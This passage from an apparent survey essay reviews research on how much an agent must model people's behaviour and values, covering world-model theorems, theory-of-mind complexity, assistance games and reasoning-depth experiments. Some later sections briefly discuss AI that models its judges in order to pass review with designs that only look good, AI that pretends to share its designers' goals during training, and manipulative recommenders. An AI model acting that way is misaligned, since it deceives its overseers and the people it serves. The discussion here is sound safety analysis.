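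Their proof assumes an upper limit on *G*, which they leave for later work to establish, and they don't know how to run the method on large problems. The method limits only what the agent learns from its environment. The agent chooses a simplification by starting from probabilities for all the environments that might be real, so, like the bully, it may need a lot of computation to find out what it can leave out.

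Using beliefs also takes effort. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) penalize an agent for the information its choices carry about its beliefs, as the theory of rational inattention penalizes learning. In one simulation, the agent chose among three options whose average rewards it believed to be around −1, 0 and 1, with considerable uncertainty about each. When the penalty was small, it often tried the options that looked worse, in case one of them was really the best. As the penalty rose through moderate levels, it stopped choosing the worst-looking option, then the middle one, until it always chose the one that looked best.

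When the penalty for using information was very high, the agent chose almost at random. That can't be the best response, because always taking the third option also uses no information and earns a higher reward. The randomness seems to come from the algorithm, which starts with equal probabilities for all the options and adjusts them for a fixed number of steps. When applying its beliefs about a person case by case isn't worth the penalty, an agent does better to treat everyone in the way that works best on average.

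### What broad competence requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good at a wide range of goals must have an internal model of the world. For such agents, this refutes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 claim that intelligent behavior doesn't need an internal model because an agent can respond directly to the world as it finds it.

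They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that each action, taken in each state, leads to each possible next state. The agent's goals are sequences of steps, such as going to the kitchen, turning on the dishwasher, then returning to the charger. The number of steps is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.25, this agent achieves it with probability at least 0.6.

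The theorem says that anyone who can see how the agent would act for each goal can work out a world model from this alone. If the true probability of a transition is *P*, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the bound gives these limits on the error:

| Goal depth | No failures beyond the best agent's | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
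|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The error bound of 0.71 is no constraint, because an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5. But if an agent achieves goals with a thousand steps even a tenth as often as the best agent does, it must have accurate information about the world.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot hands out leaflets, and a visitor accepts one with probability 0.3. The robot's goal is to offer ten leaflets and end up with either at most *r* acceptances or more than *r*, and its actions show which outcome it is trying for. "More than *r*" is the better bet when *r* is 2 (62 percent), and "at most *r*" is better when *r* is 3 (65 percent). A robot that always chooses the better bet therefore switches from "more than *r*" to "at most *r*" when *r*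 reaches 3.

An observer who sees the switch can conclude that the probability of acceptance is between about 0.26 and 0.35. If the robot offers 100 leaflets and switches at 30, the observer can narrow the range to 0.296 to 0.306. A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, but switching too far from the right point would make it fail too often, so the limit on its failures also limits the error in the estimate.

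The theorem does not require an agent to account for rare events when the goal depth is low. If a visitor reacts angrily one time in a hundred, the error bound at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than the probability of anger, so even an agent that performs optimally on such goals might treat the angry reaction as impossible. At depth 1,001 the bound falls to 0.004, so the agent's behavior must reflect that some visitors get angry.

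Richens and colleagues also prove that agents don't need a world model if their goals depend only on the immediate result of their next action. A robot whose only goal is to make the next visitor smile needs to know that a joke works more often than a compliment, but not whether they work 90 and 80 percent of the time or 20 and 10 percent. No method could recover these probabilities from such an agent's behavior, even if it always chooses correctly.

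Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem put no useful limit on the error. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as goal depth increased, at the rate the theorem would suggest. The result may therefore hold for agents less reliable than the proof requires, at least in small environments.

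The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, the agent can always get from any state to any other, the probabilities never change, and the agent sees the whole state. It also assumes that the agent always acts the same way given the same goal and history. Several of these assumptions fail when the environment includes people. Someone who has lost trust in an agent may never trust it again, and nobody can directly observe another person's mood or memories. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden facts like these.

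The proofs also show only that the agent's behavior contains the information, not that the agent consults a model when it plans. A huge table listing what to do in every situation for every goal would satisfy the theorem. The table's designer would still need to know how people respond, so an agent can't become this competent without someone or something putting in the effort to learn it.

### Which people an agent must tell apart

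Yamin, Deka and colleagues extended this work in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (June 2026) to agents that must discover one fixed, hidden fact about their environment. The agent can learn this fact only from what has happened so far, just as a shop assistant can learn a new customer's type only from how the customer behaves.

Their first theorem is that when two types require different actions at the same point, an agent that does nearly as well as possible with both must have different memories of them by then. Suppose one kind of customer needs a frank answer and the other a tactful one, a wrong answer reduces the agent's reward by 10, and any good policy reaches the moment of answering at least half the time. An agent that can't tell the two apart must answer at least one kind wrongly at least half the time, so it loses at least 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 on average with that kind.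 If it loses less than 2.5 with each, its memory must distinguish them. If some answer suits both kinds, or if they call for the same actions whatever the goal, the agent can treat them as one.

The bully does something similar when he merges teachers, but Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent of any design needs the remaining distinctions. They add that if the agent's memory is good enough to predict the value of many small test goals, it also contains an approximate model of what each action leads to next.

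The test used a maze with a single fork, where the agent had to reach either the upper or the lower exit. In half the trials the controls for up and down were reversed, and the agent could find this out only by trying them. An agent that remembered its last few steps succeeded 88 percent of the time, and agents with a longer-lasting memory 75 to 78 percent. An agent without memory succeeded only 19 percent of the time, although it could have reached 50 percent by always committing to one direction. Training had pushed it toward both directions, so it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out.

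When the agents first reached the fork, the researchers could not tell from the agents' internal states whether the controls were reversed, because the agents had no evidence either way yet. After an agent had tried one direction and come back, the researchers could tell 97 to 100 percent of the time if the agent had memory, but only half the time if it didn't.

### How hard it is to track beliefs

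Even when an agent should distinguish between people, doing so can take an impractical amount of computation. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016) studies a basic task in theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others and use these to predict what they will do. An observer who knows how a situation began and sees a series of actions must decide whether a statement about beliefs is true at the end. For example, if Ben puts his keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Carol then moves them, the observer might have to decide whether Ben still believes they are in the drawer.

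This case is easy, but van de Pol and colleagues prove that the general problem is PSPACE-complete. Like the hardest of Conitzer and Sandholm's problems, it probably has no solution method that is fast in every case.

The problem is already hard for statements with only one level of belief, although psychologists often blame the difficulty on reasoning at several levels, as when Ann thinks that Ben thinks that Carol knows. It also remains hard with only a few people and a short statement, as long as there can be many actions and many facts to keep track of.

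The problem becomes manageable if there are few actions and only a few possibilities for what happened in each. If Ann isn't sure whether Ben looked back as he left, for example, she has to consider two possibilities. Ten such actions can lead to 1,024 versions of what happened, and thirty to more than a billion. An agent can therefore follow what people believe through a short episode, but may have to give up some accuracy in a long and ambiguous one.

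These are worst cases, and people somehow cope with daily life. The model covers only beliefs and assumes that everyone in the story is logically omniscient, like Good's agent. A method that also accounted for people's wants and reasoning mistakes would require even more computation.

### Starting with the cheap model

An agent can save much of this effort by using a simple model of a person until it fails. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, tested this on people finding their way through mazes. Satisficing is Herbert Simon's term for accepting what is good enough, and mentalizing means working out what is in someone's mind.

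The 122 participants, recruited online, completed 687 paths through six mazes. Sometimes they saw the whole maze and one exit, sometimes the whole maze and four exits without knowing which was theirs, and sometimes the exit but only the part of the maze near them. A program then tried to predict each step.

The simplest model assumes that the person knows the maze and knows which exit is which, so it only has to infer which exit the person wants. Two other models each drop one of these assumptions. The full model considers four possible goals, 24 ways the person might think the exits are arranged, and whether the person knows the maze, which makes 192 combinations. This is still a drastic simplification, since there are more than 10⁷⁸ ways to place walls on a grid of that size.

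The switching method begins with the simplest model and adds up how surprising each of the person's steps is. When the total passes a threshold, it checks which of the three simpler models best explains everything so far and continues with that one. It also raises the threshold by half, so that it doesn't keep switching models. In the table, a lower surprise score means better predictions.

| Model | Average surprise | Time per path (milliseconds) |
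|---|---|---|
| Person knows the maze and the exits | 47.8 | 1.2 |
| Person knows the maze but not the exits | 49.0 | 1.5 |
| Person knows the exits but not the maze | 45.6 | 1.4 |
| Full model | 43.7 | 33.2 |
| Switching | 34.2 | 2.6 |

The switching method took less than a tenth of the full model's time and still predicted better. Pöppel and Kopp explain that the full model considers so many possible explanations that almost any step seems possible, so its predictions are rarely badly wrong but also rarely confident. Hosiasson showed that a finer source of evidence is worth at least as much as a coarser one it includes, when that worth is calculated with the agent's own probabilities. The finer source may not actually help an agent whose probabilities are poor to begin with, and the full model started by treating all 192 combinations as equally likely.

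The comparison favors the switching method, however, so its saving in time is a firmer result than its accuracy. Its score for a path appears to come from applying its final model to the whole path, including steps it had already seen when it chose that model. The researchers also designed the simple models to match the three conditions they had created, but an agent that meets strangers has no list of such conditions. When participants had to search for their exit, the switching method averaged 48.8 and the full model 48.9.

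### How the results fit together

Pynadath and Marsella's bully needs only a few models because he has two actions and one fixed set of goals. Richens and colleagues' agent has to do well at a great many goals, and almost any difference in how the world responds will matter to at least one of them. Value equivalence connects these cases, because many models are good enough for a short list of policies and value functions, and adding to the list rules them out until only the true model is left. How much an agent needs to know about people therefore depends on how many different things it must do with them. An agent that only sells them train tickets can treat nearly all of them alike, which it couldn't do if it had to negotiate with them, teach them and keep their trust for years.

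The world-model theorem applies to whatever states the agent's goals refer to. If the goals refer only to whether a customer buys or leaves, the agent needs accurate probabilities for buying and leaving, and it can ignore anything about the customer that doesn't affect those probabilities. An agent could also be very good at engineering with only a crude model of people, if few of its goals depended on the details of how people respond. The theorem also doesn't show that broad competence is worth the resources needed to acquire it. If every prediction uses resources, an agent might do better to be competent at fewer things.

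Both results concern what people will do, and neither shows that an agent must learn the values people would endorse after reflection. Teachers with different values can behave the same way, so a bully can know exactly when a teacher will punish him without knowing how much she cares about him. The bully's 66 teachers all care about their students differently, but any one bully needs at most five models to predict everything they will do.

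Pynadath and Marsella allow for an agent that cares directly about what is in someone's mind. A teacher might prefer that students like her rather than fear her, even if they would obey her equally well either way. Behavior equivalence would group the two kinds of student together, but utility equivalence would separate them because she prefers one to the other. An agent would likewise have reason to distinguish people by their considered values if its own utility depended on those values, or if the values affected behavior that mattered to its goals.

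## How far the cost argument applies to human values

Pynadath and Marsella's bully could ignore how much his teachers cared about him. Other agents deal with people in more varied ways, and some may be built to help people. These agents may have more reason to learn what people value.

### Behavior, preferences and considered values

Dana buys a pack of cigarettes every morning. An agent could model her behavior by predicting that she will buy another pack tomorrow. It could model her present preferences, such as whether she would switch to a milder brand if the shop stocked one. Or it could model her considered values, or what she would endorse after reflection. If Dana thought calmly about her health and money, she might conclude that she wants to stop smoking.

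*Thoughts on Human Models* similarly distinguishes what people want on reflection from proxies that engineers can measure, such as approval. It compares a model of approval to a stack of past exams. Just as a student who studies only past exams can score well without learning the subject, an agent that models only Dana's approval can please her without giving her what she would want on reflection.

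### What an indifferent agent gains from a deeper model

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives a test for whether a fact could be worth knowing. The test uses a diagram that includes the agent's decision and its utility, with an arrow from each item to whatever it directly affects. A fact can have value only if it would add information about the utility that the decision can affect, given everything else the agent observes.

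One of their examples is a program that predicts university applicants' grades. In this example, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's grades. If the program's input includes the school, adding the student's race doesn't improve the prediction. Without the school, race is useful because it helps predict which school the student attends.

Like race in this example, Dana's values affect the shop's profits only through what she does, so knowing them is worth nothing to a shop that can already predict what she will do. The test shows whether a fact could have value but not how much, which depends on the kind of dealing.

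Modeling people's values adds almost nothing in routine dealings. A shop with years of sales records can order the right number of cigarette packs without knowing whether its customers wish they could quit.

New situations are different because the records don't cover them. Suppose the shop could order a crate of nicotine patches, which would earn 10 if its customers want to quit and lose 6 if they don't. If the two are equally likely, ordering earns 2 on average. A shop that knew the answer would order only if its customers wanted to quit and would earn 5 on average, so knowing is worth 3. But the shop could also stock a few patches and see whether they sell, which might be cheaper than finding out what its customers think about smoking.

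An agent can bargain better if it knows people's reasons. Suppose a field is worth 100 to a developer, and the farmer who owns it refuses any cash offer below 90. If the farmer refuses because the field contains family graves, the farmer would accept 50 and a promise to protect them, which would cost the developer another 5. If the farmer has some other reason, that offer would fail. The two cases are equally likely, and the developer can make only one offer. Offering 90 gains 10, while offering 50 and the promise gains 45 half the time, or 22.5 on average. If the developer knew the reason, it could choose the better offer in each case and gain 27.5 on average, so the knowledge is worth 5. If it could make a second offer at no cost, it could try the lower offer first and gain the same 27.5 without knowing the reason.

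The developer needs to know only what the farmer will accept. Any regret the farmer would feel after reflection matters to the developer only if it would lead to a lawsuit, say, or turn the neighbors against selling.

Knowing people's considered values is most useful to an indifferent agent when it plans far ahead, because people then have time to reflect and act on their conclusions. A company planning a cigarette factory that will run for thirty years would like to know whether smokers would want to quit if they thought about it, since some will quit and others may vote for restrictions. But the company also needs to know how many people will reflect, which it can't learn from their considered values.

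Over a long period, the company can also change what people want. Everitt and colleagues describe a program that recommends posts and gets a reward for each click. It may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, so the program may do better by choosing posts that stir up strong emotions. Such a program makes people easier to predict instead of improving its model of them. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the program for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions no longer increases the reward.

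### One fact, two agents

An agent is choosing between two designs for an apartment block. Plan X has private gardens, and plan Y has a shared courtyard. The future residents' considered values favor either privacy or company, with equal probability. Whichever they favor, the residents will rent the same apartments at the same price and never complain, so both hypotheses predict the same behavior. An agent that wants only profit gets 10 from plan X and 8 from plan Y. An agent that cares about the residents gets 10 if the plan fits their values and 0 if it doesn't.

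| | Residents value privacy (0.5) | Residents value company (0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent agent, plan X | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Indifferent agent, plan Y | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Indifferent agent, better plan in each case | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Caring agent, plan X | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Caring agent, plan Y | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Caring agent, better plan in each case | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Learning the truth is worth 5 to the caring agent, because it raises that agent's average from 5 to 10. The indifferent agent gains nothing from learning it, because that agent builds plan X either way.

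The caring agent also has to stop improving its evidence at some point. Evidence that is right 80 percent of the time is worth 3 to it, and evidence that is right 90 percent of the time is worth 4. If the improvement costs 1.5, the agent should settle for 80 percent, because the improvement is worth only 1.

Knowing the residents' values is worth nothing to the indifferent agent only because the residents behave the same way in both cases. Suppose instead that residents who value company would dislike plan X enough to move out, cutting its profit to 4. Plan X would then be worth 7 on average, and the agent would choose plan Y for 8. If it knew the residents' values, it could get 10 in one case and 8 in the other, an average of 9, so the knowledge would be worth 1. The agent would be using that knowledge only to predict who will move out, and a direct forecast would work just as well.

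### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the caring agent's position into a general design, now called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which is set by the human's utility function. The human knows this function, but the robot doesn't. The robot's fixed goal is therefore to get the human what the human wants, and it has to learn what that is. If it sees someone longing for coffee in the morning, it should learn to make coffee, not to want coffee for itself. The shared reward gives the robot a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach, although nobody has programmed either as a goal.

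In their example, a person wants some mix of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1. The robot considers every value of θ in that range equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

A robot that learned nothing would make 50 of each item, for a reward of 50. If the person makes two of whichever item they prefer, the robot can make 90 of that item, for an expected reward of 67.5. A robot that knew θ exactly could expect 67.8. Seeing which item the person prefers is therefore worth 17.5, and further detail about the preference is worth less than 0.3. If working out that detail costs more than it is worth, even a robot whose only goal is to serve this person should stop.

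The person can do better by teaching the robot. When θ is 0.49, the person gets slightly more reward from making two staples than from making one of each item. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that in the best arrangement, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. The person gives up a little reward to show the robot that they have almost no preference between the two items.

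Later work has looked for the details that are worth asking a person about. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a robot that collects food for someone and has narrowed its choice to two routes. Both routes pass a cherry and neither reaches a pear, so those two can't affect the choice, and the robot asks only about an apple and some corn. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) note that people can't attend to everything while teaching. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it away from the laptop but forget to keep it away from people. Their robot works out which features the teacher neglected, offers pairs of movements that differ in those features, and tells the person what to look at. In simulations with few questions, this targeting improved results by up to 30.8 percent over the standard method.

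Computing how to help people can be hard even for an assistant that cares about them. Early assistance games had about ten possible reward functions or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study repeated interactions between a human and an assistant. The human knows something that the assistant can learn only from the human's actions. They give efficient methods that approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best joint plan would have earned, and prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

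People often don't know their own reward functions either. *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* describes an attempt to model this with the example of someone who can't tell whether they like durian until they try it. The robot then needs beliefs about the person's beliefs about what they like, which is much more to keep track of. According to the essay, assistance games were never widely adopted because they were too hard to apply to large models. By 2022, the usual method was to train one model to predict which outputs people prefer and then train another to score well on those predictions, with no explicit account of the person's uncertainty. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids modeling the reward at all, partly because a slightly wrong model can lead to harmful behavior. Its robot instead tries to increase a person's ability to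 affect what happens.

### Why behavior does not settle what people want

The two hypotheses about the residents in the apartment example predict the same behavior, so it isn't obvious how even the caring agent could learn which is true. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general.

They split a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner turns what the person wants into what the person does, and it contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, π, and looks for a pair such that

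p(R) = π.

Many pairs of reward function and planner predict the same cigarette purchases. Dana may want cigarettes and be good at getting what she wants. She may want nothing at all and buy cigarettes regardless. Or she may hate cigarettes and be so bad at pursuing her goals that she always does the opposite of what would serve them. Any reward function can explain the observed behavior if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always acts that way.

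More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer also has no safe action, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behavior would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation of Dana has to generate her behavior, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behavior alone. The explanation that she wants nothing is only slightly longer than that program, because it just adds a reward of zero. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation also adds almost no length, and it yields the opposite account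 of what she wants. Counting running time doesn't help either, because the absurd explanations run about as fast as a program for the behavior alone.

A sensible explanation is probably longer. It has to specify how much each bias distorts each choice, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also needs judgments about what counts as a mistake, which vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length as a conjecture, supported by the long failure to find a simple method of inferring preferences from behavior.

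People nevertheless judge one another's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions can't come from observing behavior alone. Examining what happens in a person's head might also help. In their example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game with Bob. She may want Bob's money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think he has the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same action, but the calculations in Alice's head would differ, so an observer who knew how to interpret them could tell the motives apart.

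A model of values therefore takes more computation than a model of behavior, because it needs everything in the behavior model plus assumptions that no amount of behavioral data can supply. An indifferent agent that already predicts people perfectly has no reason to add those assumptions.

No real agent predicts people perfectly, though, and an imperfect predictor may gain by modeling goals. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward function is usually shorter to describe than a list of actions and carries over better to new environments. Someone who knows that Dana is saving for a house can predict many purchases they have never seen her make. But an indifferent agent needs only a reward function that predicts well, and Dana might not recognize that function as her values.

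Considered values are also partly about behavior, because a complete model of Dana would include what she would say after a month of reflection. Her answer might depend on whom she talked to that month and which questions came first. Someone has to decide which version of the month counts, because her behavior doesn't determine it. A caring agent could ask people what they regard as a fair way to reflect. This would take less computation than working it out from first principles, but it would still rely on their assumptions.

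An assistant could also model only the uncertainties that affect its help. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that learns people's goals and biases while advising them, so it can concentrate on those that matter for its decisions. Getting the biases wrong can lead it to infer the wrong goals, so an assistant can't save effort by assuming that people are rational.

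### Whether a superintelligence would know what its designers meant

A superintelligence would probably understand most of what its designers meant by an instruction. If they can still retrain it or shut it down, it has a lot at stake in predicting them, and it can spread the effort of learning about them over many dealings. For example, if it were asked to design a transit system, it would know that they don't want one that saves money by never stopping for passengers.

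An agent that aims only to pass its designers' review would have more reason to learn what they will notice, approve and punish than what they would endorse after years of reflection, which they may not know themselves. *Thoughts on Human Models* warns that a system which models its judges may produce a transit design that looks good to them but isn't, if such a design is easier to find than a good one. Limited compute would make this more likely, because modeling the judges' approval takes less compute than modeling their considered values and is just as useful for passing.

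Even a complete understanding of human values doesn't give an agent a motive to act on them. If someone told the indifferent agent that the residents value company, sparing it the computation needed to work this out, it would still build plan X. Hiding its goals would also use computation. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI that only pretends to share its designers' goals during training needs extra strategic reasoning, which takes resources from its task.

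### If computation becomes very cheap

A sufficiently advanced agent would not necessarily learn human values, even if thinking took it almost no computation. When thinking takes less computation, more knowledge becomes worth having, such as a forecast of which residents would move out. But in the original apartment example, the residents' values are worth nothing to the indifferent agent, so learning them isn't worthwhile if it takes any computation at all. If it took none, Good's theorem guarantees that learning them wouldn't hurt, but that doesn't give the agent a reason to do it. Even on a faster machine, the agent could spend that time on its own goals instead.

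The better objection is that agents can rarely be sure a fact is useless. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People investigate odd things out of curiosity and sometimes find something valuable they couldn't have predicted by calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent without curiosity could notice how often this happens and adopt a policy of investigating. It might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but dig up a discolored patch of ground only when digging takes little effort.

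An indifferent agent could treat human values like the patch of ground. Suppose it estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that knowing people's considered values would someday gain it 500 units. The knowledge is then worth 0.5 units in expectation, and the agent should acquire it if it costs less than that. A powerful agent with a great deal to lose might learn much about human values out of caution alone, so the cost argument is weakest for the most capable agents, at least while people can still affect their plans.

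Even an agent with vast resources would eventually stop investigating. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that has a billion galaxies and wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy trying plausible recipes until the expected gain from another became negligible, then make the best one forever. An agent that studied people this way would stop once there was nothing left to learn about them that could affect its plans, whether or not it understood their considered values by then.

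Yudkowsky and Soares think that an agent that decides what to investigate by pure calculation would have no reason to give itself human curiosity, since it would judge the change by its present goals. They think a superintelligence would most likely work this way, but they aren't certain. If training rewarded an AI for exploring, it might come to value discovery for its own sake. Such an AI might study human values even if they were useless to it, and the computation required would matter only insofar as it set back the AI's other goals.

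### Knowledge that comes with training

An AI trained on human writing picks up knowledge of human values in training, without any decision about whether that knowledge is worth acquiring. This is a good objection to applying the cost argument to today's language models, and tests of those models provide evidence of how much of this knowledge they have.

The objection doesn't remove the cost of inference. A model trained on thousands of discussions of regret may still not work out what Dana would regret unless its task calls for it. Human writing also contains many conflicting accounts of what people value. It includes the normative assumptions people make about one another, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks, but the agent would still need a reason to rely on those assumptions when it acts.

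Early knowledge of human values may still affect what an AI comes to want. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that this knowledge makes later training more likely to build the AI's motives around human concepts such as honesty. By contrast, natural selection could not make people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept. Carlsmith also finds it plausible that the motives of current AIs would look strange to us if we understood them. Early knowledge would then give developers a better chance of producing an AI that cares about human values, but it wouldn't be enough by itself.

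### Whether designers should limit human models

Designers can influence how much an AI learns about people by choosing its training data and tasks. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that designers should put more effort into systems that learn as little as possible about people. If such a system produces a transit design that people like, their approval is better evidence that the design is good, because the system knew too little about them to tailor the design to their tastes. Mistakes in its programming might also do less harm. For example, an error that reversed the sign of its goal would be much worse if the goal were human welfare than if it were solving puzzles. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

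Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that building AI without human models is difficult, because so many tasks depend on what people want. Even a set of puzzles contains some information about whoever wrote them. They suggest that an AI trained in an artificial environment would be less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Following that suggestion would rule out the way today's language models are trained.

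Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, debated the proposal with Garrabrant, who by then supported it mainly for the sake of oversight. Inspectors might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but Garrabrant doubted that they could tell whether a system thinking about people was trying to help or manipulate them. Shah agreed that the second distinction is harder but was more optimistic that inspectors could make it.

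Shah argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task. A system that sells things needs to understand people no matter how its designers train it, while a system that does physics may need to know very little about them. Garrabrant pointed out that designers who judge how a system reasons, as well as its results, teach it about themselves. Shah accepted this and suggested, as an illustration, that such feedback might multiply a physics system's information about people by ten but add only one percent to a sales system's.

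Shah and Garrabrant still disagreed about what to do. Shah guessed that a plan based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work as one that avoids human models. Garrabrant found all the available plans unsatisfactory and wanted researchers to keep exploring both kinds, since they carry different risks.

Shah also doubted that a very capable system would stay ignorant of people. A physics system with goals of its own might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the people who control them, and it could learn quickly. A human model would have little value to such a system only while its plans didn't involve people. Garrabrant replied that the approach was never meant to be permanent, because human values have to shape the future at some point.

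## Experiments on how much people reason about one another

Economists and psychologists have tested whether people reason more about one another when the stakes are higher, and whether they stop when another step would add too little. Most of these experiments use small games played for money. People usually do reason further when the stakes are higher, but it is less clear whether they stop because more thought wouldn't be worth the effort.

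### A game of undercutting

In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2014) used a game in which two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra tokens. If both name the same number, each gets 10 extra.

A player who ignores the opponent says 20, because that guarantees the most tokens. A player who reasons one step ahead realizes that the opponent may say 20, in which case 19 would earn 39 tokens. A player who reasons two steps ahead realizes that the opponent may have worked this out too, which makes 18 the best answer. The same reasoning continues down to 11, where it stops because the best reply to 11 is 11.

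In Alaoui and Penta's model, a player takes the next step of reasoning if its value is at least its cost. The value depends only on the game's payoffs, and the cost depends on the player's ability. The player never looks more than one step ahead, like an agent following the myopic rule, because nobody knows what they would learn from thoughts they haven't had.

Suppose each step is worth 10 tokens to Mia when the bonus is 20, and 40 tokens when the bonus is 80. The effort of her first four steps is equivalent to losing 2, 6, 15 and 50 tokens. With the small bonus she takes two steps and reaches 18. With the large one she takes a third and reaches 17. The fourth step takes so much effort because she would have to notice that the argument repeats itself, after which further steps would take almost none. If a still larger bonus made each step worth 60 tokens, she would take the fourth step and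 continue to 11. Raising the stakes can therefore change a person's depth of reasoning a great deal or not at all.

How deeply Mia reasons limits how deeply she plays but doesn't settle it. If she has taken three steps but thinks that her opponent, Leo, has taken none, she should say 19. In the simplest version of the model, the number of steps in her play is the smaller of

her own steps, and the steps she expects of Leo + 1.

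If Leo is the better reasoner, she can't match his depth, so she reasons as far as she can. Someone who sees her say 19 learns only that she took at least one step of reasoning.

In this model Mia reasons three steps against every opponent, even if she then uses only one of them. A player who wanted to save effort would stop as soon as further steps couldn't change her choice. Alaoui and Penta say that their model can also describe this player if some of its quantities are reinterpreted. Both kinds of player would make the same choices, so Mia's choices can't show which kind she is.

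### What students in Barcelona chose

Alaoui and Penta tested the model on 120 undergraduates at Pompeu Fabra University. They gave each student a label to influence what the students believed about their opponents. They labeled half the students by subject, as "math and sciences" or "humanities." The other half took a test of logic and strategy puzzles and learned only whether their score was high or low. The labels had to make students expect better reasoning from the science students and the high scorers, but didn't have to measure real ability.

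Each student played against someone with the same label and against someone with the other label. They also played against a number that a student with the other label had chosen when facing someone who shared that student's label. This tests whether players think about their opponent's beliefs, because a humanities student might reason less deeply against another humanities student than against a scientist. The bonus was either 20 or 80 tokens, worth 1 or 4 euros. The students saw no results until the end, so they couldn't learn from one game to the next.

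The table shows the average number chosen. Lower numbers correspond to more steps.

| Player's label and bonus | Against the same label | Against the other label | Against a number chosen within the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science or high score, 20 tokens | 17.3 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Science or high score, 80 tokens | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.9 |
| Humanities or low score, 20 tokens | 16.9 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
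| Humanities or low score, 80 tokens | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.5 |

The larger bonus lowered the average number chosen in all six comparisons, always by a statistically significant amount. The opponent's group had less effect. Science students and high scorers chose higher numbers against the other group, as the model predicts, but only when the bonus was small. Alaoui and Penta suggest that these students expected the other group to reason roughly as well as they did when enough money was at stake. Humanities students and low scorers didn't adjust to their opponents, which fits the model if they didn't consider anyone much weaker than themselves.

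The humanities students and low scorers also chose lower numbers throughout. Lower numbers normally count as deeper reasoning, but some of these may reflect confusion. Choosing at random gives an average of 15.5, almost exactly what this group averaged with the large bonus. They weren't all guessing, though, since their most common choices were still 17 and 18.

The larger bonus also made low numbers a better gamble. Ignoring ties, a student who says 17 instead of 20 gives up 3 tokens for a chance at the bonus. With a bonus of 20, the gamble is worthwhile if the opponent has at least a 15 percent chance of saying 18, and with a bonus of 80, 3.75 percent is enough. A student could therefore have chosen a lower number when the bonus was larger without reasoning any further.

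### Raising the stakes without changing the odds

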